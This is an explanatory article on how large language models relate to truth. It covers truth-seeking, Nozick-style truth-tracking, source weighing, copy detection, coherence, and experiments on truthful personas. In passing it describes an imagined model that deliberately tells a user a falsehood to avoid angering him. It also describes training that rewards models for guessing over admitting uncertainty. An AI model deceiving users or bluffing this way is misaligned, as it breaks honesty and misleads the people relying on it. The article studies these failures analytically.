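# Truth-seeking and truth-tracking in large language models

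## What truth-seeking, truth-tracking and representing truth mean

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text to produce text. Almost a billion people now use them or similar general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many of the questions people ask are factual. Research on how these models relate to the truth uses three main ideas. Truth-seeking means forming and revising answers through a process that aims at truth, which includes challenging what the model already treats as true. Truth-tracking means holding a belief that would have been different if the facts had been different. An internal truth representation is a pattern inside the model that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false.

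A model can seek truth, track truth or represent truth without doing the other two. It can also answer correctly without doing any of them, because the people who wrote its training text were mostly right. This makes it hard to tell whether models represent truth or only what people commonly say, and whether a model can find a popular error that no text has corrected.

### How a language model learns

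A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, to reduce the network's mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. This objective doesn't measure truth, so if most writers finish a sentence with the same misconception, the network lowers its error by predicting the misconception. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of why models state falsehoods, adds that a model trained on too few incorrect or misleading examples can fail to recognise common misconceptions.

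In post-training, developers adjust the weights again to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Raters prefer answers that look right to them, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that this can favour plausible-sounding answers over faithful ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that on most tests a model scores better by guessing than by admitting that it is unsure. Neither training stage, then, is designed specifically to reward truth, though both reward it much of the time.

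While the network processes a sentence, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. These change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a weighted sum of the activations.

Whether any of this amounts to belief is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, points out that a person can learn the capital of France from a model merely because its internal states contain the information, even if those states are not knowledge. A belief is a particular kind of state, one that is correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false. Under a working definition that avoids this dispute, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, uses it in related tasks and maintains it when challenged. This definition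 implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

### Honesty, truthfulness and truth-seeking

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system, each as an implication that holds for every statement $S$:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

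$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Take away "undeluded" and an honest system will sincerely pass on its mistakes. (A system that believes nothing and says nothing satisfies all three, as Evans and colleagues note, so the definitions are only interesting for systems that say something useful.)

They recommend truthfulness as the public standard because anyone can check a statement against the world without working out what the system believes. They also worry that if developers enforce only honesty while some falsehood still earns reward, training will push the system towards believing the falsehood. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws the same distinction and observes that even an agent that knows very little can always be honest, while truthfulness may be too demanding.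 It also sets out when the two coincide and when they do not, which bears on whether rewarding true answers will produce an honest model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

Honesty compares a statement with a belief, and truthfulness compares a statement with the world. Neither asks how the model arrived at the belief or what would change it. That is where truth-seeking comes in, and *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* introduces it with an imaginary model called LatGPT. The year is 1543, the model has learned from vast amounts of church text, and a user asks (in Latin) whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. LatGPT might respond in three ways:

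- It reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct but that the user is a clergyman who will be angry to hear it, and answers that heliocentrism is false. This is dishonest.
- It reasons that heliocentrism contradicts the Pope, concludes that the theory is false, and says so. This is honest but not truth-seeking.
- It reasons that astronomical observations are a more reliable source than the Pope and that heliocentrism explains the past ones better, then answers that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations. This is honest and truth-seeking.

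The dishonest answer and the merely honest one have identical wording and differ only in the reasoning behind them. The truth-seeking answer is the least definite of the three, so truth-seeking does not guarantee arriving at the truth.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own parametric beliefs (those that training stored in its weights) through reasoning. The definition doesn't specify when a model should do this, and a model can hardly question everything every time. Adding a requirement that beliefs change towards the truth would mean deciding what counts as truth, which could be predictive power, fit with some fundamental reality, or surviving attempts at falsification. All of these are hard to turn into a training signal outside fields like mathematics. The paper therefore proposes listing seven things that truth-seeking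 is not and looking for a measure of each.

The example also assumes that LatGPT has access to observations that it can weigh against what the Pope says. A model that had read only church pronouncements would have no basis for changing its belief, however well it reasoned.

### Tracking the truth

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of that work, asks what separates knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. His answer has four conditions. A person S knows a claim p when:

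1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

A true belief tracks the truth when it meets the last two conditions. Both concern situations close to the actual one. Condition 4 requires that S would still have believed p had things gone slightly differently while p stayed true, which doesn't follow from p being true and S believing it.

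Two of the cases Nozick discusses show what conditions 3 and 4 exclude. In the first, Henry drives through a region full of expert papier-mâché copies of barns and happens to look at a real one. His belief that it is a barn is true, but if it had not been a barn, it might well have been a copy, and he would still have believed it was a barn, so condition 3 fails. In the second, a dictator is killed, the newspapers print the story, and then every paper and broadcaster falsely denies it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. If he had heard them, he would have believed them like everyone else, so condition 4 fails.

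The newspaper case applies closely to language models. If a model's training text happened to include the accurate first reports and few of the denials, the model would hold a true belief by luck.

Nozick's full theory also holds fixed the method the person used to form the belief, which matters here because the difficulty with models is telling one method from another. Philosophers have raised serious objections to the theory as an account of knowledge, and some prefer a rival condition called safety (roughly, that S would not believe p unless p were true). The conditions are useful for describing how a belief can depend on the facts, whichever side is right about knowledge.

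Can a model that has only ever read text satisfy condition 3? For a good deal of ordinary information, probably yes, at second hand. Had Oslo been in Sweden, atlases and encyclopaedias would have placed it there, and a model would have learned that instead. The dependence runs from the fact to the writers and from the writers to the model. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this inherited constraint "derivative answerability" and contrasts it with "live answerability", where a new discrepancy can still reach the output through a search tool, a sensor or a program that the model runs. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". From a calibrated assay, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake, the sentence is strongly answerable to the sample. From a model that produces it because such numbers suit the genre, it is weakly answerable,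 though the words and their truth conditions are identical. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for patterned support that makes getting things right more likely.)

When a model copies what people write, its claims depend on the facts only second-hand, through the writers' beliefs. This dependence fails exactly where those beliefs do not depend on the facts. If the model repeats a popular error, for example, its claim does not depend on the facts any more than the writers' belief did.

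### Four things a model may be doing

**Repeating what is frequent.** The model gives the answer that appears most often in its training text. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, an early large model, would repeat the misconception that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A subtler version occurs when the prompt contains the relevant information. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which describes work from 2023, models asked whether a conclusion follows from a given premise may instead rely on whether the conclusion appears in their training data.

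**Weighing sources.** The model gives some sources more weight than others, as LatGPT does when it ranks observations above the Pope. A few trusted sources can then outweigh the majority. This still depends on a trusted source being right and on the model having learned which sources to trust.

A model carries **an internal truth signal** if its activations differ between statements it treats as true and statements it treats as false. The signal alone would not explain how the model sorted the statements. If most of the true sentences in a test are common and most of the false ones are rare, a probe could score well by detecting how common a sentence is.

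**Finding a conflict among its beliefs.** The model detects that a claim conflicts with its other beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is the more fragile of the two because it has not ruled out an incompatible claim. Assessing each belief separately would miss this difference.

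They turn this into a number. A probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, and everything it does not label false counts as a claim the model has not rejected. The stability of a belief $P$ is then

$$\gamma(P) = \text{the share of unrejected claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t,$$

where $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe labels as beliefs. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$ they probe the model's activations on a sentence of the form "Given x, P". They compared beliefs that had similar probability when taken alone, across 12 models and three subject areas. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average when a user challenged them in conversation. That is decent evidence that a belief's neighbours matter to how firmly a model holds it. It falls short of showing that a model can notice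 a conflict unprompted and work out which of the clashing claims is the wrong one.

### The Great Wall from the Moon

A *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* cartoon made the popular claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon in 1932, 37 years before anyone stood there, as Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* recounts. People who repeated the claim then were not tracking the truth, because they would have said the same thing whether or not the wall was visible.

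Today a model can reject the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon through a recalled correction, which is a rejection learned from text that had already rejected the claim. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005), for example, states that the wall is not visible from the Moon and quotes the Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean: "No man-made object is visible at this scale." Neil Armstrong could not make out any man-made structures from the lunar surface either. A model that simply gives the most common answer in its training text might now be right too, if debunkings of the claim outnumber repetitions of it.

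A model can also reject the claim without any of that, from three facts that appear in texts with no interest in the myth. The wall is usually less than 6 m wide. The Moon is about 384,000 km away. The human eye can separate details about one arcminute apart, a sixtieth of a degree. For a small angle, the apparent width of an object in radians is its width divided by its distance:

$$\theta \approx \frac{6\ \text{m}}{3.84 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{radians}$$

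One arcminute is about $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ radians, so the wall appears about 19,000 times too narrow for the eye to see. This conclusion does not depend on the exact inputs. López-Gil (2008), in *Is it Really Possible to See the Great Wall of China*, uses the Moon's nearest distance, 350,000 km, and gets a factor of 17,000. Scientific American's *No, You Can’t See the Great Wall of China from Space* assumes a generous width of 10 m and still finds a line about one ten-thousandth of an arcminute thick. The wall's great length makes the claim sound plausible, but it is not part of the calculation.

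A careful reasoner would object that people can see things they cannot resolve. Stars are visible though they are far less than one arcminute across, and experiments cited by López-Gil found that people can see a long dark line on a bright background when it is only about two arcseconds wide, a thirtieth of an arcminute. But from the Moon the wall is about 0.003 arcseconds wide, roughly 600 times too thin to be seen even as such a line, and its stone and earth do not shine like a star.

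From low orbit, at 160 km, a wall 6 m wide spans nearly 8 arcseconds, which is too narrow to resolve but wide enough in principle to detect as a line. Poor contrast hides it, because the wall is much the same colour as the ground around it. The sources on low orbit were also unreliable. China's first astronaut, Yang Liwei, said that he had not seen the wall, while the American astronaut Eugene Cernan said that it was visible from between 160 and 320 km. The European Space Agency published a photograph of it from space and about a week later acknowledged that the picture showed a river. A model that had memorised "you can't see it from space" would give the same confident no for low orbit as for the Moon, while a model that calculated the wall's apparent width would be noticeably less sure about low orbit.

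On the Moon question, recall and arithmetic both lead to "no", so one cannot tell from the answer which the model used. Asking the model to show its working helps less than one might expect, because López-Gil and Scientific American have published the calculation, and a model can recall that as easily as the answer.

### Evidence that could tell the routes apart

The easiest test is to change the facts in the question. For example, researchers can ask whether an imaginary dark wall, 200 km wide and running across pale desert, would be visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Anything wider than about 112 km spans more than one arcminute at that distance, roughly the limit of what the eye can resolve, so arithmetic gives "yes", while a recalled correction about the Great Wall of China still gives "no". This is close to an experimental version of Nozick's condition 3. Researchers can also change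 who makes a claim, or how many times it appears in the prompt, to see whether the model responds to the quality of the sources or just to the number of repetitions.

Other evidence requires control over training. If researchers write the training text, they can vary how often true and false answers occur and whether the false ones follow a consistent rule, to test whether frequency alone determines which answers the model comes to treat as true. They can also further train an existing model on documents that all presuppose that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, then check whether the model ever detects the conflict with the wall's width and the Moon's distance.

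Probes measure a model's activations directly, but they help answer the question only if the test statements include some whose truth and popularity differ, such as common falsehoods and obscure truths. Written reasoning from deployed assistants is easier to collect, but it is weaker evidence because a model may use considerations that it never writes down. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* acknowledges that it did not rule out this possibility.

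Reynolds suggests comparing how much different aids help on different tasks. A search tool should help most where the model lacks access to a record, and checking the model's answers against one another should help most where they lack coherence. If every aid helped equally on every task, that would be evidence against the distinctions among routes.

The most direct test of the second question is also the hardest to arrange. It requires a popular error whose correction the model cannot have read, either because researchers removed every correction from the training text or because people discovered the error after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The model then couldn't recall a correction, but it could still guess correctly, so one right answer would not be enough.

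## What theory says about learning truth from text

Facts about the world affect what writers believe, writers' beliefs affect what they write, and the text affects what a model learns. When a model has learned a claim only from people's statements, whether the model meets Nozick's tracking conditions for that claim depends on all three steps.

A little probability makes this exact. Take any one step, and compare the chance of a "yes" at its end when there was a "yes" at its start with the chance when there was a "no". Call the difference $d$. A perfect step has $d = 1$, and a step whose result has nothing to do with its starting point has $d = 0$. If each step depends only on the one before it, the differences multiply:

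$$P(\text{model accepts } S \mid S) - P(\text{model accepts } S \mid \text{not } S) = d_{\text{writers}} \times d_{\text{text}} \times d_{\text{model}}$$

Suppose the three differences are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.5, so the model is about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false. If any of the three is zero, the product is zero, however large the other two are. Better training on the same text raises only the third difference.

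Writers' beliefs fail to track a fact when nobody has investigated it, or when everyone who writes about it learned it from the same mistaken book. Text may also differ from what its writers believe, because people write fiction, jokes and lies, and rarely write down what every reader knows. Evans and colleagues list training on human web text among the techniques that may lead to non-truthful AI, and suggest annotated, curated text instead, which would bring the text closer to what its writers believe. Finally, a model may learn little about a fact that appears in only a handful of documents.

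In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) describe a thought experiment in which someone replaces every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". They expect the model to come to believe the new sentence, and they are probably right that it would repeat it. But the rest of the data would still include paint catalogues, fruit growers' guides and *Snow White*, all written by people who had seen ordinary apples. The multiplication above covers only what a model learns from people asserting or denying the claim itself. The training data also contains related claims, made by other writers, that bear on whether the claim is true. For example, the Great Wall's width and the Moon's distance bear on whether the wall is visible from the Moon.

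### Weighing sources that disagree

Suppose ten web pages assert a claim, one page denies it, and nobody else has written about it. Each of the ten has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that it is right on yes-or-no questions of this kind 60% of the time. The page that denies the claim has a reliability of 0.95. How probable is the claim?

Bayes' rule answers this by multiplying odds. A page of reliability 0.6 is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. For the denial, the same ratio is $0.05/0.95 = 1/19$. Starting from even odds, and treating the pages as independent (whether or not the claim is true, one page's mistake makes no other page's mistake more likely), the result is

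$$\text{odds} = 1.5^{10} \times \frac{1}{19} \approx \frac{57.7}{19} \approx 3.0$$

or a probability of about 75%. A model that practised frequency matching, which means giving each answer the probability with which it appeared in training, would put the claim at 10 in 11, or 91%. The good page counts for a little more than seven of the weaker ones. Against seven it would narrowly win, and against eight it would lose.

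Now suppose that the ten pages contain the same words as before, but nine were copied from the tenth. Together they count as one piece of evidence, so the odds that the claim is true are $1.5/19 \approx 0.08$, a probability of about 7%.

A reader usually doesn't know whether pages copied one another. If the reader starts by giving even odds to full independence and to all ten pages repeating one original, the probability that the claim is true is still only about 7%, well below the midpoint between the two cases. Ten independent pages of reliability 0.6 would all assert a true claim only 0.6% of the time, whereas ten copies always agree, so unanimity is strong evidence of copying. A prior chance of about 1 in 1,700 that all ten copied is enough to lower the claim's probability to 50%. Treating copying as all or nothing exaggerates the effect somewhat. The 75% figure requires near-certainty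 that the pages are independent, which is seldom justified for web pages.

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter on a yes-or-no question has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, a majority of 25 voters is right about 85% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

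With $p = 0.4$, adding writers makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time. So when a large majority of writers repeat an error, either $p$ was below one half on that question or the writers were not independent. More text of the same kind doesn't help in either case.

### Estimating reliability and detecting copies

So far the reliabilities have come from nowhere. In practice someone has to estimate them from the same conflicting data, and the estimate is circular, because a source is reliable if its claims are true and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. Database researchers call this problem truth discovery or data fusion. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate it with five sources that list where five computer scientists work:

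| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

Only Source 1 is right throughout. Sources 4 and 5 both copied Source 3, and Source 5 added a mistake of its own. A simple vote among the sources gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

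Without the two copiers, the remaining three sources each list a different employer for Carey. Dong and colleagues break the tie by accuracy. For a question with one true answer and $n$ false ones, a source of accuracy $A$ multiplies the weight of its answer by $nA/(1-A)$. The sources for UCI, AT&T and BEA have accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4. With five possible false answers, their answers get weights of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, and the three answers that no source gave get 1 each. UCI therefore has 92% of the total weight. When $n = 1$, the formula reduces to $A/(1-A)$, the ratio in the ten-page calculation.

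The method finds copiers by looking for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth without any contact, but they will seldom give the same false answer when many are possible. Suppose two sources each have accuracy 0.6, there are five possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under Dong and colleagues' formulas, a shared true answer is about 1.5 times as likely if one source copies the other as if they are independent, and a shared false answer is about 10 times as likely. These ratios compound quickly over several questions. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example about US state capitals in which the probability of independence is 0.00004 for one pair of sources and 0.79 for another.

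The full algorithm starts by giving every source the same accuracy and then repeats three steps until the accuracies settle:

1. Estimate who copied whom, given the current view of which answers are true.
2. Recompute the probability of each answer, discounting votes that were probably copies.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.

The algorithm should account for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a much-copied source would win the first vote, its answers would then look true, and sharing true answers is not treated as a sign of copying. The algorithm does not always converge. It can switch back and forth between two answers, in which case Dong and colleagues stop it.

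One test of truth-finding methods used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores to identify each book's authors, and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. Simple voting among the stores was right for 71% of the books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying between stores raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Treating similar author lists as partial support for one another added two more points. A vote among only the stores that others copied most was right 58% of the time, which was worse than a simple vote among all the stores.

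A popular misconception is harder to handle than a bookseller's typo, because the basic model assumes that mistakes spread evenly over many false answers. If people are all drawn to one wrong answer, then $n$ is effectively 1, and in the example above a shared mistake is only 2.2 times as likely under copying as under independence. The algorithm then can't easily separate copied mistakes from independent ones. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection also becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, and that copying may pass through intermediaries. These methods work only because most sources are good on most questions. If nearly every source on a subject shares the same errors, the algorithm will rate a dissenting source as unreliable.

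Nobody programs a language model to run such an algorithm. Predicting text rewards a model for learning that a tabloid and a textbook say different things, but it doesn't directly reward learning which to believe. Researchers have proposed that something similar could still emerge, either through a truthful persona, through claims that occur together, or because consistent text is easier to compress.

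### What coherence can and cannot do

A model could also notice that a claim conflicts with other things it believes. Say it holds A and B at 0.95 each, and A and B together rule out C. If C is true, at least one of A and B must be false, so

$$P(C) \le P(\text{not } A) + P(\text{not } B) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10$$

A model that assigns C a probability of 0.8 is incoherent. If it bought a bet on each of the three claims at a price equal to the probability it assigns, and each bet returned 1 if the claim was true, it would spend 2.70 and could get back at most 2.

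This doesn't determine which belief should be lowered. The inequality can be rearranged as $P(A) + P(B) + P(C) \le 2$, which is symmetric in the three beliefs. The model can cut C to 0.10, or keep C and cut A and B to 0.6 each, and the total change is 0.7 either way. Minimising the sum of squared changes instead lowers each belief by the same amount, leaving A and B at about 0.72 and C at about 0.57. If A and B are true and C is a popular error, the model has become coherent by weakening two true beliefs, and it still assigns the error a probability above one half.

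Knowing where the numbers came from helps. Suppose each of the three claims rests on separate evidence, so that A and B start at odds of 19 to 1 and C at 4 to 1. Ruling out the case where all three are true and rescaling the rest leaves A and B at 82% each and C at 28%. But suppose the support for C is twelve copied pages of reliability 0.6 that the model has counted as independent. C then starts at about 130 to 1 and ends at 93%, while A and B fall to 52%. If the model instead counts the twelve pages as one source, C ends at 13% and A and B at 89%. Checking for coherence is therefore no substitute for weighing sources properly, because a model that overcounts repetition will resolve the conflict in favour of the error.

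Philosophers have asked a more general question: does the fact that a set of claims hangs together make it more likely to be true? Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, and Olsson (2005), in *Against Coherence*, both study witnesses who report independently. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, $n$ witnesses each report one claim of a story. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly $i$ of the claims are false, and let $x$ be the probability that a witness reports a false claim divided by the probability that a witness reports a true one. Then

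$$P(\text{whole story true} \mid \text{reports}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_n x^n}$$

If the witnesses are worthless, $x = 1$ and the denominator adds up to 1, so the story is exactly as probable as it was before anyone spoke, however well the reports fit together. Olsson stresses that agreement can amplify credibility the individual reports already have, but cannot create any. Independence matters just as much. The writers of a fan encyclopaedia about an invented world agree closely because they read the same books and each other's work, and believers in a conspiracy theory agree for the same kind of reason.

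Coherence is an imperfect guide to truth even when witnesses are independent and each deserves some credence. Suppose two three-part stories have the same starting probability of 0.1. In the first, the chances that exactly one, two or three parts are false are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. In the second, they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. With good witnesses ($x = 0.1$), the reports make the first story 76% probable and the second 79%. With poor ones ($x = 0.5$), the first is 30% probable and the second 28%. Whichever story is called more coherent, it is therefore the less probable one at some level of witness reliability. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no ranking of all stories by coherence, computed from the probabilities of the claims alone, can avoid such reversals, and Olsson proved a similar result for numerical measures of coherence. Bovens and Hartmann allow a partial ranking, in which one story counts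 as more coherent only if it comes out ahead at every level of reliability.

### Can a text predictor have beliefs about the world?

The calculations above all assign degrees of belief to a model, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. As Fisher (2024) reports, Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. On their reading, indifference requires only having no attitude to the truth, so a system with no attitudes qualifies. They call it soft bullshit when there is no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims.

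Fisher objects that a thing with no intentions doesn't say anything. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh" without being a careless speaker. She proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a model bullshits when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. She argues that models can do this but don't have to. In an early conversation, ChatGPT produced a detailed and apparently invented account of the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November 2023, its response was that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that the system had begun to check its answers. That is possible, but developers can also train a model to decline such questions without adding any check, and two conversations are not enough to tell which happened. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks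 that Fisher and other critics have not fully answered the argument on its own terms. He argues that the bullshit charge has implausible implications and that asking what function such systems have is more helpful.

Whoever is right about the word, the argument is about attitudes toward the truth, and a system can track the truth without having one. A thermometer has no such attitude, but its reading still depends on the temperature.

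*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes an argument that bears more directly on tracking. Developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so if models have any beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, had already replied to earlier arguments of this kind, which they think confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and people track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so was useful. A model might likewise represent what is true as a means of predicting text. (The claim that training only ever rewards token prediction is also too strong for current assistants, which go through post-training.)

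The reply shows that beliefs about the world are possible, which is all Herrmann and Levinstein claim. It is most persuasive where writers are mostly right, because knowing the facts then helps to predict the text. Where an error is popular, predicting the text requires knowing what people say, and knowing the truth helps only with the few documents that get it right. *Are language models rational?* raises a further difficulty, which is that imagining also represents the world but, unlike belief, doesn't have truth as its standard. A model that can continue both an astronomy textbook and a story about a flat Earth represents both, and there must be some way to distinguish the one it believes from the one it can merely write. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like internal state, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing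 the output.

Arai and Tsugawa deny that a model's sentences represent the world. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, whose inferentialism explains the meaning of a sentence by what follows from it and what it rules out, under norms that speakers enforce on one another. On this view, saying "P is true" expresses a commitment to P and doesn't claim that P matches reality. They add a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, in which human ratings during post-training act as the sanctions that make an answer correct or incorrect. They argue, partly from the example of the rainbow-coloured apples, that nothing guarantees that the model's sentences correspond to the facts, because people can rewrite the training data and change the ratings at will.

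That is a good argument that the connection is fragile, but a weak argument that none exists. Someone could also deceive a child with forged textbooks, and we would not infer that children with accurate textbooks learn nothing about the world. The comparison is imperfect, because a child can also look at an apple, and Arai and Tsugawa restrict their claim to models that take in only text. The consensus theory also has trouble accounting for popular errors. If raters share a misconception and reward it, the misconception is correct by that standard, and the model has no other truth to discover. Brandom himself distinguishes what a community does from what it ought to do, so everyone could be wrong, but ratings record only what the raters do. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other tensions, including that inferentialism concerns whole propositions while a network computes with continuous vectors.

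A different approach is to ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with three tasks: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each task they took 500 cases and put 16 different prompts to the model about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. They then fitted a model in which a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, drives all the responses to a case. The chance of a yes in a yes-or-no decision follows

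$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{yes} \mid z) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds $z/(1-z)$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each prompt. If a language model simply reacted to the wording of each prompt, a $z$ inferred from some of its answers would say little about the others.

For the most capable models, the inferred number ranked held-out responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of their variation. Results for weaker models were much worse. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. The predictions for capable models also held up reasonably well on kinds of prompts and tasks that were not used in the fitting. Hypothetical bets thus turn out to be informative, which weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 argument that behaviour offers little evidence about a model's beliefs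 and that bets are useless because nobody can pay a model.

These results are good evidence that capable models have something stable enough to call a degree of belief, at least on problems like these. They don't show what the belief depends on. A model that had learned a popular error would also give consistent probabilities, decisions and bets, and Smolin and Wilder's tasks did not test cases where the truth differs from what people commonly say.

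## Training experiments: what models learn from contradictory text

When researchers write the training text themselves, they know which statements are true, how often each one appears and which supposed source it comes from. The baseline for such experiments is frequency matching. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the documents that address a question answer "yes", and that the model gives "yes" a probability $q$. Its average loss, the quantity that pre-training reduces, is

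$$-f\log_2 q-(1-f)\log_2(1-q)$$

and this is lowest when $q=f$. If 70% of the documents answer "yes", a probability of 0.7 costs the model 0.88 bits per document, while a more confident 0.9 costs 1.10. A model with nothing to go on except the question therefore does best by copying the proportions, whichever answer is true.

Training a model to predict contradictory text might still favour the truth if truthful writers resemble one another, if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, or if scattered errors are harder to learn than a consistent rule.

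### Truthful writers as a group

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "persona" for what a group of similar writers has in common. For example, a health agency and a newspaper write about different subjects, but they may share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that has learned which writers belong together can predict how one of them would answer a question that writer has never discussed.

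They tested the idea with invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, one of which was randomly chosen to count as true, so $\text{op}(3,2)$ might be 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). Every equation began with a label for its writer. In one version of the corpus, two writers used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and a third used them at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap, so there was no truthful group. Four more writers appeared with only three of the operators. They trained a small model from scratch and tested how it completed these four writers' equations for the fourth operator.

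When the corpus contained a truthful group, the model gave true answers for the new writer who had been truthful about the other three operators, and false answers for the one who had been untruthful. Without a truthful group, the model gave false answers even for the most truthful new writer, because the original writer most similar to that one was wrong about the fourth operator.

The true meanings were chosen at random, so nothing about addition itself made it the true meaning. The model learned which writers to group together, and it can learn this about untruthful writers just as well. Linear probes could read both the true and the false answer from its activations, whichever writer's label came first. Their accuracy was 79% to 100%, compared with 24% to 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model had apparently learned both answers and used the label to choose between them.

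If large models also hold both answers, a little further training might change which one they give. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on truthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers to unrelated questions truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it.

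This result fits the idea that Alpaca has a general truthful mode it can switch into. But Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to answer "no" more often without learning anything about truth. On 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. The researchers also say they don't know which features the truthful group has in common, so the features might be superficial, such as style.

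### True statements near other true statements

The arithmetic model had a label for every writer, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked whether a model could separate true from false without labels or stylistic clues. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also claim that the Earth is flat.

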